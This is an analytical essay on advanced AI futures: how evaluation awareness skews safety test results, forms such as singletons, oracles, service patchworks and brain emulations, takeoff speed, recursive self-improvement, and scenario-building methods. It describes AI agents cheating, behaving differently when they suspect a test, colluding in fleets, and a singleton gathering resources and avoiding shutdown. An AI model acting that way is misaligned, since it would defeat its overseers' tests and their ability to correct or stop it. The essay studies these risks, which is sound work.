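Extrapolating from these results to superintelligence would be rash, but some expectations about the next few generations of models seem reasonable if developers keep building them in roughly the same way.

Greater capability alone probably won't determine whether a model behaves well or badly. AISI saw no clear relationship between capability and attempts to cheat, so anyone who wants to know how often a new model tries to cheat will have to measure it. Each attempt could still have worse consequences as models get better at hacking. Shared errors may also become more of a problem if more accurate models continue to agree with each other more often.

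Measuring behaviour will also take more runs as agents become more capable, because they will get longer tasks, and longer tasks seem to bring more variation between attempts. If a model does something terrible once in 10,000 runs, a test of 300 runs will miss it 97% of the time, while a million runs in ordinary use would produce about a hundred cases. As a rule of thumb, no failures in n independent runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3/n, so 100 runs without a failure can't rule out a rate of 3%.

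Running a test more times won't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. OpenAI lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limitations of its results for Astra. People usually worry that a model will behave better when it thinks it's being watched, but it may also behave worse, because an agent that thinks it's in an exercise may see no harm in attacking what it finds there. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. After its own incident in July, AISI couldn't say for certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, and its early analysis found mixed evidence.

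A little arithmetic shows how badly this can mislead. If a model takes a share a of its test runs to be tests, then

measured rate = a × (rate when it thinks it's a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it thinks it's real)

Suppose a, the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, is 90%. If the model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't, its measured rate will be 1.9%, far below the 10% rate in what it takes to be real work. If the two rates were swapped, the measured rate would be 9.1%, although the model would misbehave only 1% of the time in what it took to be real work. As a approaches 100%, the test gives no information about behaviour in real work.

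More capable models will presumably get better at spotting tests, so this problem is likely to grow. Developers can partly address it by monitoring their systems in actual use, and OpenAI says it is broadly deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour. But such monitoring detects bad behaviour only after it has happened.

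## Forms advanced AI could take and paths to them

Tests of today's models are a good guide to advanced AI only if advanced AI is a stronger version of those models. Many writers have expected something else, such as one machine that becomes more capable than everything around it, an economy of small programs, or copies of human brains. These forms would behave and fail in different ways. Which form arrives depends largely on whether present methods are enough to build advanced AI, how fast takeoff is, and who owns the strongest systems.

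### One agent in charge

Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky both took seriously the possibility that recursive self-improvement could make one project's agent far more capable than everything else. Yudkowsky calls this "FOOM". Bostrom calls a world with one decision-maker at the top a singleton. To create one, an AI would need a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a big enough lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) sets a stricter test, requiring the agent to have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make.

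The final goal of an agent like this would matter more than anything else about it, because nobody would be able to bargain with it or correct it. If the goal were open-ended, the arguments for expecting the agent to gather resources and avoid shutdown would apply fully, since it would plan far ahead and have no strong rivals. Its developers would have to get the goal right before the agent gained its lead.

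Predicting this form means assuming that one system will improve very quickly while everyone else's stay roughly where they are. That is a strong assumption, because rivals can buy similar chips and hire each other's staff.

### Systems that answer or obey

Bostrom also asked whether people could get the benefits of superintelligence without building an agent that acts freely in the world. He distinguished four kinds of system. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has a broad mandate, such as keeping a country's power grid running, and acts on it without further orders. A tool, such as route-planning software, has no goals.

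With an oracle or a tool, a person decides whether to act on each answer but may be unable to judge it. If hospital managers ask for the cheapest way to shorten a waiting list, a powerful search through possible plans might return one that works by discouraging doctors from referring patients. Bostrom worried about tools because a program that searches hard enough can find a solution nobody would have wanted, even if it has no goals of its own. A genie could do more damage with the same plan, since it might carry the plan out before anyone had read it. Criminals could also get effective advice from an oracle.

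In 2026, oracles, genies and sovereigns look more like ways of using a model than separate kinds of machine. A model is an oracle when it answers a question in a chat window and close to a genie when someone tells it to fix a bug. It gets closer to a sovereign when scaffolding runs it for weeks with instructions to keep a website online. An oracle's safety therefore depends on its users' willingness to keep using it only for answers, and they can often save time and money by letting it act.

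### Services and patchworks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that together can do any task, including developing new services. He thought it was a mistake to picture superintelligence as a mind with goals. Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation program, for example, turns a document into French and stops. In a talk published by EA Global (2018), Drexler said agents would be useful products of this technology but not central to it.

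Drexler still expected AI to speed up AI research, but he saw no need for any system to rewrite itself. Some services would design better services, as engineers use computers to design better computers. He also used the orthogonality thesis to argue against the idea of universal drives. If a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, it can have a bounded one, such as finishing a translation by noon, which gives it little reason to gather resources.

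This shows that safe and very capable services are possible, but not that people will stick to them. Drexler argued that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value" beyond what services provide. Companies have since invested heavily in general-purpose agents that work for hours without supervision, presumably because customers also want to hand over the work of breaking a project into services and checking each one. Drexler did grant that services bring risks, since criminals could use them and someone could build a dangerous agent with them. He also thought people needed to study how to stop a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

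*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) develops that last concern, arguing that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. In the paper's example, a group of agents produces a financial report that no member could produce alone. One agent takes on the report and delegates parts of it. Another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then puts the report together.

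The argument for expecting a patchwork is mainly economic. The best general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, and the number of specialised agents grows to meet that demand. Tomašev and colleagues think specialists may keep a slight price advantage even if general models become much cheaper.

That advantage could become too small to matter. Suppose a general model costs $1 per task and a specialist costs 10 cents. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload is falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, both prices would fall 64-fold in three years, and the specialist would save less than 1.5 cents per task. A company with a billion tasks would still care, but many customers would pay the difference to avoid choosing between specialists.

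A patchwork could fail even if every agent in it passed its safety tests. Agents might collude, or each might do its part correctly while the group did something harmful, and it would then be hard to say who was responsible. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a patchwork might reach general intelligence without anyone noticing, since there would be no single new system to test. This could happen suddenly if someone released a better program for dividing work among existing agents. They suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can.

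### Copies of human brains

The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines engineers creating advanced AI by scanning a human brain in fine detail, modeling how each type of cell processes signals, and running the whole model on a computer. If the model is accurate enough, it thinks and behaves like the person whose brain they scanned. Hanson calls such a model an em. Engineers could build one without understanding how intelligence works, as long as they understood how the parts of a brain work.

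Ems would be the easiest form of advanced AI to predict psychologically, because they would have human memories, loyalties and ambitions, but their circumstances would be much less familiar. An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience a year in under nine hours. Its owner could copy it as easily as any other file, so Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few unusually productive people. He expects competition between these copies to push wages down to about the cost of running them.

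Copying a person also copies their faults, and a ruthless person who could make a million loyal copies would be dangerous even if the machine were not misaligned. Ems could also suffer, so mistreating them would be a serious wrong. Hanson expected ems to arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, but that now looks unlikely because nobody has emulated a human brain, while language models have advanced very quickly.

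### Whether present methods are enough

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers could keep scaling up computing, models and data, or discover a fundamentally new method. Groups of AI agents could become much more capable than their members, and AI could speed up its own development. All four can happen at once, and progress on one may help the others.

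The most basic disagreement about how advanced AI will arrive is probably whether scaling alone is enough. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence. As Sarma and colleagues summarise his case, models that produce text one fragment at a time lack an internal model of the world, have no grounding in the senses and can't plan. He proposes systems that learn by observing the world and predicting abstract features of what comes next. Given a video of a glass falling off a table, such a system would predict that the glass breaks, without having to predict where every splinter lands. In 2024 LeCun said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

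People who expect scaling to work point out that models' prediction errors have fallen in a regular way as computing and data have grown over several orders of magnitude. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth in effective computing by multiplying three trends: a 1.5-fold gain in computing per dollar, 2.5-fold growth in spending and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms. The result is about 11-fold, which they round down to 10. If that continued for a decade, effective computing would grow by a factor of 10 billion. But nobody knows how much more capable this would make models, and Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of good public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

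LeCun's claim about planning looks weaker now that agents complete some research tasks that take people several hours. Some sceptics also claim that present systems can't invent the methods that would replace them. Genewein and colleagues list recent results that count against this, including OpenAI's use of AI to construct a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. If the proof holds up, it is hard to maintain that these systems can't do original work. Still, a computer can check a formal proof cheaply, whereas testing a new way to build AI takes expensive experiments. Success in mathematics also doesn't answer LeCun's objection about the physical world.

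Genewein and colleagues, who are not pessimistic about AI, report a fairly broad consensus that current methods need additions to reach human level, such as the ability to keep learning after release. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a new method, and both sides could claim to be right if a language model that learns continuously turns out to be enough.

The answer affects predictions of how advanced AI would behave, as well as when it might arrive. A language model with a better memory would probably still draw its character from human writing, as the persona account suggests. A system that learned mostly from video and robot sensors might not, in which case much of what researchers have learned about today's models would no longer apply.

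### How fast takeoff could be

People who disagree about takeoff are often measuring different things. Sarma and colleagues compare two influential definitions. Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if months to years, and slow if decades or centuries. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

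Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast, since doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. A takeoff could also be slow by his definition but much faster by Bostrom's. If fairly weak AI doubled world output between 2030 and 2034, AI reached human level at the end of 2034, and superintelligence followed six months later, Christiano would call the takeoff slow and Bostrom would call it moderate.

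Beyond the definitions, researchers disagree about how much warning people would have of major advances in AI. Christiano argues that AI will speed up research slightly before it speeds it up a lot, and that people will deploy each improvement and see its effects before the next big one. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the decisive gains could happen inside one laboratory, faster than anyone outside could follow.

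A simple calculation shows why both views are plausible. Suppose AI does a share f of research work almost instantly, people do the rest at their usual speed, and every part is necessary. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Christiano is right that the doubling comes first, but if getting from 90% to 99% takes only a few months, the warning may be of little use.

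The researcher Tom Davidson built a much more detailed model of this feedback in 2023. It tracks hardware costs, the efficiency of training and how quickly AI can take over research tasks from people. Under a wide range of assumptions, AI may go from helping research a little to being able to fully replace researchers in only a few years. Sarma and colleagues warn that the result depends mostly on uncertain guesses about how fast automation proceeds, and that nobody has systematically tried to replicate the model.

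Other researchers think a decade or more could separate the full automation of AI research from superintelligence, because ideas become harder to find or because experiments need computing power that software can't supply. In the calculation above, these bottlenecks are the work that stays slow however good the AI becomes. If that work makes up a tenth of research, research can never speed up more than tenfold.

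### Whether AI research already accelerates itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to find out how strong the feedback is now. They ask when AI progress would be "self-sustaining", meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. Their condition comes down to a product of three quantities:

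r × x × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort. It is set at 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The variable x is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The 6.5 means doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

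The condition is therefore met if those 4.5 points at least double the research effort available for finding the next improvement, which takes roughly 15% more effort per point. If AI provides less, progress slows once the other inputs stop growing.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point in a model's score currently makes engineers about 9% more productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

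The fourfold figure is probably too high. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial described by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but thought they had been 20% faster. Engineering is also only part of research, so total research effort would rise less than engineers' productivity.

The estimate could also be too low. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the effect would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for recent models have become six times as efficient each year, rather than three. With that figure, and research effort still tripling each year, the threshold falls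 to about 9%, almost exactly the estimated effect. If research effort has instead been growing ninefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the threshold rises to about 31%.

The calculation is useful mainly for identifying what to measure. In a July note on an earlier version of the paper, published by METR (2026), two of its authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI research probably wasn't sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026, but how far it was from doing so is very uncertain.

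Even above the threshold, a shortage of computing could limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals the quality of the algorithms (A) multiplied by the computing used for training (T), but only until A reaches T. After that, better algorithms don't help. If T is fixed at 100, capability can't exceed 10,000. There is some evidence that past improvements in algorithms depended on growing amounts of computing, though nobody knows how strict the limit is.

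An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could improve rapidly at software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but slowly at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration.

### How concentrated ownership could be

A faster takeoff makes a small lead matter more. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival, but if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Cunningham and colleagues expect that a fast acceleration could turn small gaps in technical skill into large gaps in power, between countries as well as companies.

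The form that AI takes doesn't determine who controls it. Two companies could change or switch off most of a patchwork of a million agents if the agents all ran on those companies' models. Control over a single very capable model could be less concentrated than that if its developer published the weights and thousands of organisations ran their own copies.

Takahashi, who first presented his paper in Japanese in 2018, combines technical limits and politics in a tree with four possible outcomes. In simplified form it has three forks:

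1. Can people build machines that act without human instructions, at something like human level and at a realistic cost? If they can't, the result is the "upper-bound" scenario, in which AI never reaches human ability.
2. If they can, could any machine improve enough to gain a decisive advantage? If physical or technical limits prevent it, the result is an "ecosystem" of agents that depend on each other. People depend on them too, so shutting the ecosystem down would be about as practical as shutting down the internet.
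3. If a decisive advantage is possible, does something such as a treaty stop anyone from gaining it? If so, the future is multipolar. If not, one agent becomes a singleton.

Six constraints determine which branch events follow: how much autonomy machines can have, whether they can redesign themselves, how much energy computing needs, how fast machines can upgrade their hardware, how hard it is to outdo rivals, and how far apart a machine's parts are.

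The constraint on outdoing rivals suggests that modest leads don't bring control. To stay ahead of other agents, an AI has to predict what they will do. If there are 10 possible moves at each step, looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much computing, so an agent with a thousand times its rival's computing power would see only three steps further. Distance also limits how fast an agent can respond. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so an agent spread across the planet can't react as a whole to something that happens faster than that.

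These are good reasons to doubt that a slightly better AI would take over the world. They are weaker against an AI that finds a shortcut, as good chess programs do by not examining every possible move. Takahashi also allows for luck. He assumes that inventions spread and that imbalances of power usually even out, but an agent with a temporary lead might use it to make the lead permanent.

The tree helps to show where politics can make a difference. A treaty against seizing a decisive advantage is vital if such an advantage is physically possible and achieves little otherwise. A multipolar future is less stable than an ecosystem, even if the two look the same from day to day, because someone could still break the treaty.

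### Who expects which path

Sarma and colleagues sort experts into three groups by their beliefs about methods, takeoff and diffusion (the speed at which AI spreads through the economy), and divide the middle group in two.

| Group | Present methods | Takeoff and diffusion | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Enough, with small improvements | AI-driven research makes takeoff quick, and AI spreads rapidly | Human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
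| Paradigm-shift advocates, nearer end | A good basis that needs specific new ideas | Gradual takeoff, uncertain diffusion | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm-shift advocates, sceptical end | Fundamentally limited | Too early to discuss takeoff | 2050s or later |
| Economic skeptics | Views vary | Progress in laboratories may be fast, but AI spreads slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

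Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a scaling maximalist in this scheme, and the scenario *AI 2027* gives the most detailed public version of that view. LeCun is a paradigm-shift advocate. Economic skeptics point to regulation, the time it takes to reorganise companies, and the decades that passed before electricity raised productivity. Their opponents reply that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and that very capable AI could help remove the obstacles to its own adoption.

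Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that economic skepticism is a separate dimension, so the groups overlap. Someone can expect present methods to produce human-level AI by 2030 and still expect offices to look much the same in 2035. That combination deserves more attention than it gets in the table, because a company could then have human-level systems in its laboratory while governments saw little reason to act, since economic statistics would still look normal.

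### Fleets of general agents

By late 2026 the largest AI developers were running many general-purpose agents at once. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a move from chatbots that produced snippets of code to agents that write and edit whole files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American lab, most of it AI, will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

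None of the proposed forms quite fits these fleets. Drexler was right that AI research could become partly automated without any one system rewriting itself, and many of the agents' tasks are bounded, but the agents are general and central to the work. Tomašev and colleagues were right to look at groups, though agents in a fleet can be copies of one model that differ mainly in their instructions. Genewein and colleagues note that such copies can share information much faster than people can, so a central agent could in effect talk to every member. A fleet organised this way might act more like Bostrom's single agent than a market.

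Agents can also influence each other without anyone planning it. In AISI's July incident, for example, later agents used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of breaking a rule on its own. If the agents never affect each other, about 10 will break it. If they can exchange messages and all of them copy the first agent to break the rule, all 1,000 will almost certainly break it, because the chance that none breaks it on its own is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

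Drexler argued that people can readily prevent superintelligent oracles from colluding. This is more plausible for a mix of systems with different makers and tasks than for copies of one model working on the same project.

Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards for the group as well as for each agent in it. With the invented numbers above, a single trial of one agent would show no violation 99% of the time, even if the whole fleet was almost certain to break the rule. Developers who run fleets therefore need to test all the agents together.

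## How a set of scenarios is built

Advanced AI could take at least five forms, takeoff could be fast, moderate or slow, and ownership could be concentrated or spread out. Those three uncertainties alone make 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations, without counting uncertainties about laws, jobs or wars. That is too many to plan for, so people who build scenarios have to reduce them to a handful without losing the ones that matter. They have procedures for doing this, but the arithmetic determines less of the result than it appears to.

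### Where the method came from

In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Leo Rosten, an acquaintance in the film world, suggested calling them "scenarios". According to strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland took up the idea at the oil company Shell. In 1972 their team warned that oil could rise from $2 a barrel to as much as $10, and by 1975 it had reached $13. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) explains that Wack thought forecasts tend to fail when people need them most, because forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today. Shell did better than most of its rivals in the oil crisis, but it often ignored its scenarios afterwards.

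Morphological analysis means listing the possible values of each uncertainty, forming all the combinations and removing the inconsistent ones. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky promoted it from the 1940s and applied it to jet engines, rockets and the law of space travel. Sweden's defence research agency developed software for it in the 1990s, and the Swedish researcher Tom Ritchey has since written much of the guidance on using it. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, credits the philosopher Leibniz with the first systematic use of the idea.

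### A list and a grid

Some well-known AI scenarios follow no construction rule. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes several futures that might follow the arrival of superintelligence. In one, a "gatekeeper" AI stops anyone from building a rival and otherwise leaves people to run their own lives. In another, a "protector" AI works for people's benefit while hiding its existence. In others, a benevolent AI dictator runs the world, or people keep a superintelligence locked up and working for them.

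Tegmark's list of scenarios is vivid and a good way to get people talking about which future they would like, but a reader can't tell whether anything is missing from it. For an AI that blocks rivals, we can ask whether it also tries to improve people's lives and whether people know it exists, which gives four combinations. The protector is hidden and helpful, the dictator is open and helpful, and the gatekeeper fits the case of an open AI that only blocks rivals. Tegmark has no separate scenario for a hidden AI that only blocks rivals, where researchers might see one promising project after another fail and never learn why.

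Many consultants build scenarios with a grid. They choose two uncertainties, give each two values, and write a story for each of the four boxes. This matrix grew out of Shell's work. *The Current State of Scenario Development* (2007) calls it the default technique, although it is one of more than two dozen. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts the techniques into three main schools and repeats another writer's complaint of "methodological chaos".

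A two-by-two matrix gives four futures, which are easy to remember, but it varies only two things. If the axes are takeoff speed and ownership, the writer still has to say something about safety in each box, and will probably pick whatever seems to fit. The scenarios then leave out what would happen if safety turned out differently in the same box. Morphological analysis allows more uncertainties but produces many more combinations.

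### From uncertainties to combinations

The family with a flight to catch illustrates the procedure. They would still make the flight after a traffic jam or a long queue at security, but not after both.

Scenario builders start by choosing critical uncertainties, which are unknowns that affect the outcome. For a family taking a trip by plane, these are whether there is a traffic jam on the way to the airport, how long the queue is, and whether they catch the flight. The departure time doesn't qualify because the family already knows it, and the price of coffee at the airport doesn't qualify because it makes no difference to the trip.

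They then set the possible values of each uncertainty. Here each has two, but the family could add a third, such as a short jam. Each combination takes one value from every uncertainty, so with N uncertainties that have v₁, v₂ and so on up to v_N values, the number of combinations is

C = v₁ × v₂ × ... × v_N

For the family, this is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

The next job is to remove combinations that couldn't happen. Going through them one by one soon becomes impractical, so analysts check pairs of values instead. The number of pairs is the sum, over every two different uncertainties, of the product of their numbers of values:

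D = v₁v₂ + v₁v₃ + v₂v₃ + ...

The family has 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 pairs to check, which is more work than checking the eight combinations. Checking pairs takes less work in larger cases. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, works through an example with five uncertainties that have 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4 values, which make 768 combinations but only 144 pairs. Nine uncertainties with four values each make 262,144 combinations but only 576 pairs, which a patient group could check in a few days.

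Checking pairs saves a lot of work because one impossible pair rules out every combination that contains it. In the example with 768 combinations, if two uncertainties have four possible values each, ruling out one pair of their values removes 48 combinations. Ritchey says a full check typically removes 90% or even 99% of the combinations.

### What counts as inconsistent

Some pairs of values contradict each other by definition. In a model of Sweden's bomb shelter policy, for example, Ritchey found that putting shelters only in the largest cities contradicted giving everyone in the country a shelter of the same quality. Other pairs conflict with what we know about the world, as in a plan to reduce earthquake damage by preventing earthquakes.

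Analysts sometimes also cross out pairs because they find them unacceptable. This makes sense when the combinations are policies to choose between. It is a bad mistake in a set of scenarios, because disapproving of a future, such as one in which an AI company takes over a government, doesn't make it less likely. Ritchey allows such value judgements but wants analysts to label them clearly.

A team can also easily cross out too many combinations. Suppose it decides that very capable AI can't be freely available because training it costs too much. If the cost of computing is one of the team's other uncertainties, the conflict is between expensive computing and free availability. Crossing out "very capable and freely available" would also remove the future in which computing gets cheap enough for almost anyone to train a powerful model. Ritchey therefore advises analysts to check whether the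 connection within each pair is direct.

But checking pairs can also leave in impossible combinations. The family misses the flight if there is both a jam and a long queue, but not if there is only one of them. So "missed the flight" can't go with "no jam" or with "short queue", and crossing out those two pairs removes three of the eight combinations. One of the remaining five has a jam, a long queue and a family that catches the flight. This combination is impossible, but checking pairs doesn't remove it because each pair of values in it is possible.

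The same thing can happen with AI. Governments might ban the public from using advanced AI, everybody might obey the law, and public use might be widespread. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. An analyst could check every group of three values as well, but nine uncertainties with four values each contain 5,376 such groups. Checking only the shortlisted combinations for three-way conflicts takes less work.

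The last steps are to select a few different combinations from those that remain and write each up as a story. Writing the story also tests the combination, because an author who has to explain how the world got from today to the end of the story will often notice a conflict that the pair check missed.

Analysts can also fix one value and see which others appear with it in the surviving combinations. For example, if the family misses the flight, the only surviving combination has both a traffic jam and a long queue.

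### How the UK government got from 32 futures to five

In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used expert workshops and morphological analysis to build a set of AI futures for 2030. According to its own report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts but may have missed some evidence or perspectives because it worked fast to be ready for that November's AI Safety Summit.

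GO-Science began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI is, how open access to it is, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. It used developments it considered fairly certain, such as further improvement in the leading models, as the background to all five scenarios.

GO-Science then gave each of the five uncertainties two extreme values. Capability, for example, ran from gradual improvement in systems that need human oversight to an early form of artificial general intelligence that improves itself and sets its own goals. GO-Science called this an unrealistically binary simplification, but it limited the set to 32 combinations (2^5) and 40 pairs of values from different uncertainties. Five values for each uncertainty would have produced 3,125 combinations and 250 pairs.

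GO-Science cut the 32 combinations to 13 by testing the values against each other. Ruling out only four pairs of values can be enough to remove that many combinations, if each pair shares a value with the next. A set of scenarios can therefore depend heavily on a few judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one of them may want a quite different shortlist.

Experts then voted on the 13 to help choose a diverse and interesting final five. Finally, GO-Science restored the detail by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis. High scores mean that AI is capable, openly available, safe and widely used, and that countries cooperate more.

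| Scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

AI scores as unsafe in both scenarios with open access and as fairly safe in all three with controlled access. Access and safety began as separate uncertainties, but they vary together across the final five scenarios. The set therefore leaves out unsafe AI in the hands of a few companies, which is the situation that worries people like Bostrom most, and AI that is both safe and open. Officials who tested a policy against this set would not have tested it in either situation.

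Cooperation never scores above 3 in any of the scenarios. GO-Science recommends stronger international collaboration, partly because problems in the scenarios are harder to manage when countries act separately. That is a reasonable conclusion about the harm done by poor cooperation. But because the set includes no highly cooperative future, readers can't use it to judge how much close cooperation would help or what might still go wrong with it.

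GO-Science deliberately left out largely benign futures. It wanted ministers to be able to test new policies, so it assumed that the UK government would take no new action, and most of the experts it spoke to thought a good outcome would require some. This is a reasonable design for finding problems, but the number of bad scenarios is not evidence that AI will probably go badly.

### What changed in 2026

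GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set using the same basic method and a new review of the evidence. The main change is a sixth uncertainty, labour displacement, which GO-Science had previously treated as part of how widely people use AI. Separating the two lets a scenario describe a world where nearly every office uses AI but most people keep their jobs. Augmented Growth, the only scenario with entirely new themes, is close to this. GO-Science added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

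GO-Science also moved constraints such as computing shortages from the access axis to the capability axis, and renamed some axes, changing "safety" to "security", for example. It defines the ends of each axis as the limits of a five-point scale relative to the present. A 1 for capability still means AI that is substantially more capable than today's. The same score may therefore describe different worlds in the two reports.

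Six axes with two values each make 64 combinations, and with five values each they make 15,625. GO-Science's account of its method still gives the 2023 figures of 32, 13 and 5, and presents the new scenarios as rewritten and extended versions of the old ones. The revision did fill one gap by including a scenario, Take-Off, that combines concentrated ownership with poor security.

GO-Science says its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use, but it acknowledges that laws, costs or distrust could keep use low. This leaves another gap, since a government could usefully test its plans against a world where hardly anyone outside a few laboratories uses extremely capable AI.

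### Fifteen million combinations

Kyle Kilian and two fellow researchers tried to keep far more detail than GO-Science did. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, use 14 uncertainties, which they call dimensions. These cover the technology, the competition around it and the measures people take to control it. Four dimensions have four possible values and ten have three, so the number of combinations is

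4^4 × 3^10 = 15,116,544

They asked people at AI companies, universities and organisations concerned with AI risk to rate how likely each value was and how much it would affect society and security. They also recruited through online forums about AI alignment, and the respondents ranged from beginners to specialists. They received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many people found hard to judge.

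Some of the average ratings bear directly on the forms of AI and paths to it that people argue about most:

| Value | What it means | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ecology | Many interacting systems that together reach or exceed human ability | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| AGI | A system as capable as humans in all domains, able to improve itself | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Multipolar | Leading companies in several countries have similar technology | 0.66 | 0.56 |
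| Centralised | One laboratory or government programme has the system | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Fast takeoff | Superintelligence follows human-level AI within minutes, hours or days | 0.45 | 0.88 |

In a 2022 survey, people who followed AI risk found an ecology of systems more plausible than a single general one, and several leading companies more plausible than one. They rated the features of a singleton as less likely but much higher in impact.

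The likelihood ratings aren't probabilities. Respondents gave 0.42 to advanced AI arriving in less than 20 years, 0.66 to 20 to 40 years, and 0.43 to more than 40 years. The three periods are meant to be alternatives, but the ratings add up to 1.51 because Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each value separately and to think of the exercise as ranking. A rating of 0.66 therefore means something like "fairly plausible", not a two-in-three chance.

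### Why the ratings don't give the likelihood of a scenario

Kilian and colleagues combine the ratings in a problematic way. AGI has a likelihood of 0.51 and a takeoff driven by competition has a likelihood of 0.55, so they give the pair the average, 0.53.

If these were probabilities and the two events were independent, the chance of both would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 0.28. However closely the events were connected, the chance of both could not exceed 0.51, the chance of AGI alone. The average of 0.53 therefore can't be the probability of both.

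The error grows with the number of values in a scenario. If 14 values are each rated 0.5, their average is still 0.5. But if each were an independent event with an even chance, all 14 would occur together about once in 16,000 times. So when Kilian and colleagues describe a whole scenario as moderately likely, it means that people found its values moderately plausible on average. We can infer very little from that about the chance of all the values occurring together.

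To turn pairs into scenarios, they used k-means clustering. This is an algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of groups so that each item is close to the average of its group. They chose four groups, then turned them into four futures:

- In Balancing Act, AI progresses slowly, remains limited and is widely available, and advanced AI is more than 40 years away.
- In Accelerating Change, companies gain power as moderately capable AI spreads faster than institutions can adapt.
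- In Shadow Intelligent Networks, general ability emerges from many connected systems, much like the services Drexler described.
- In Emergence, one project outside the West achieves a fast takeoff during an arms race, within 20 years.

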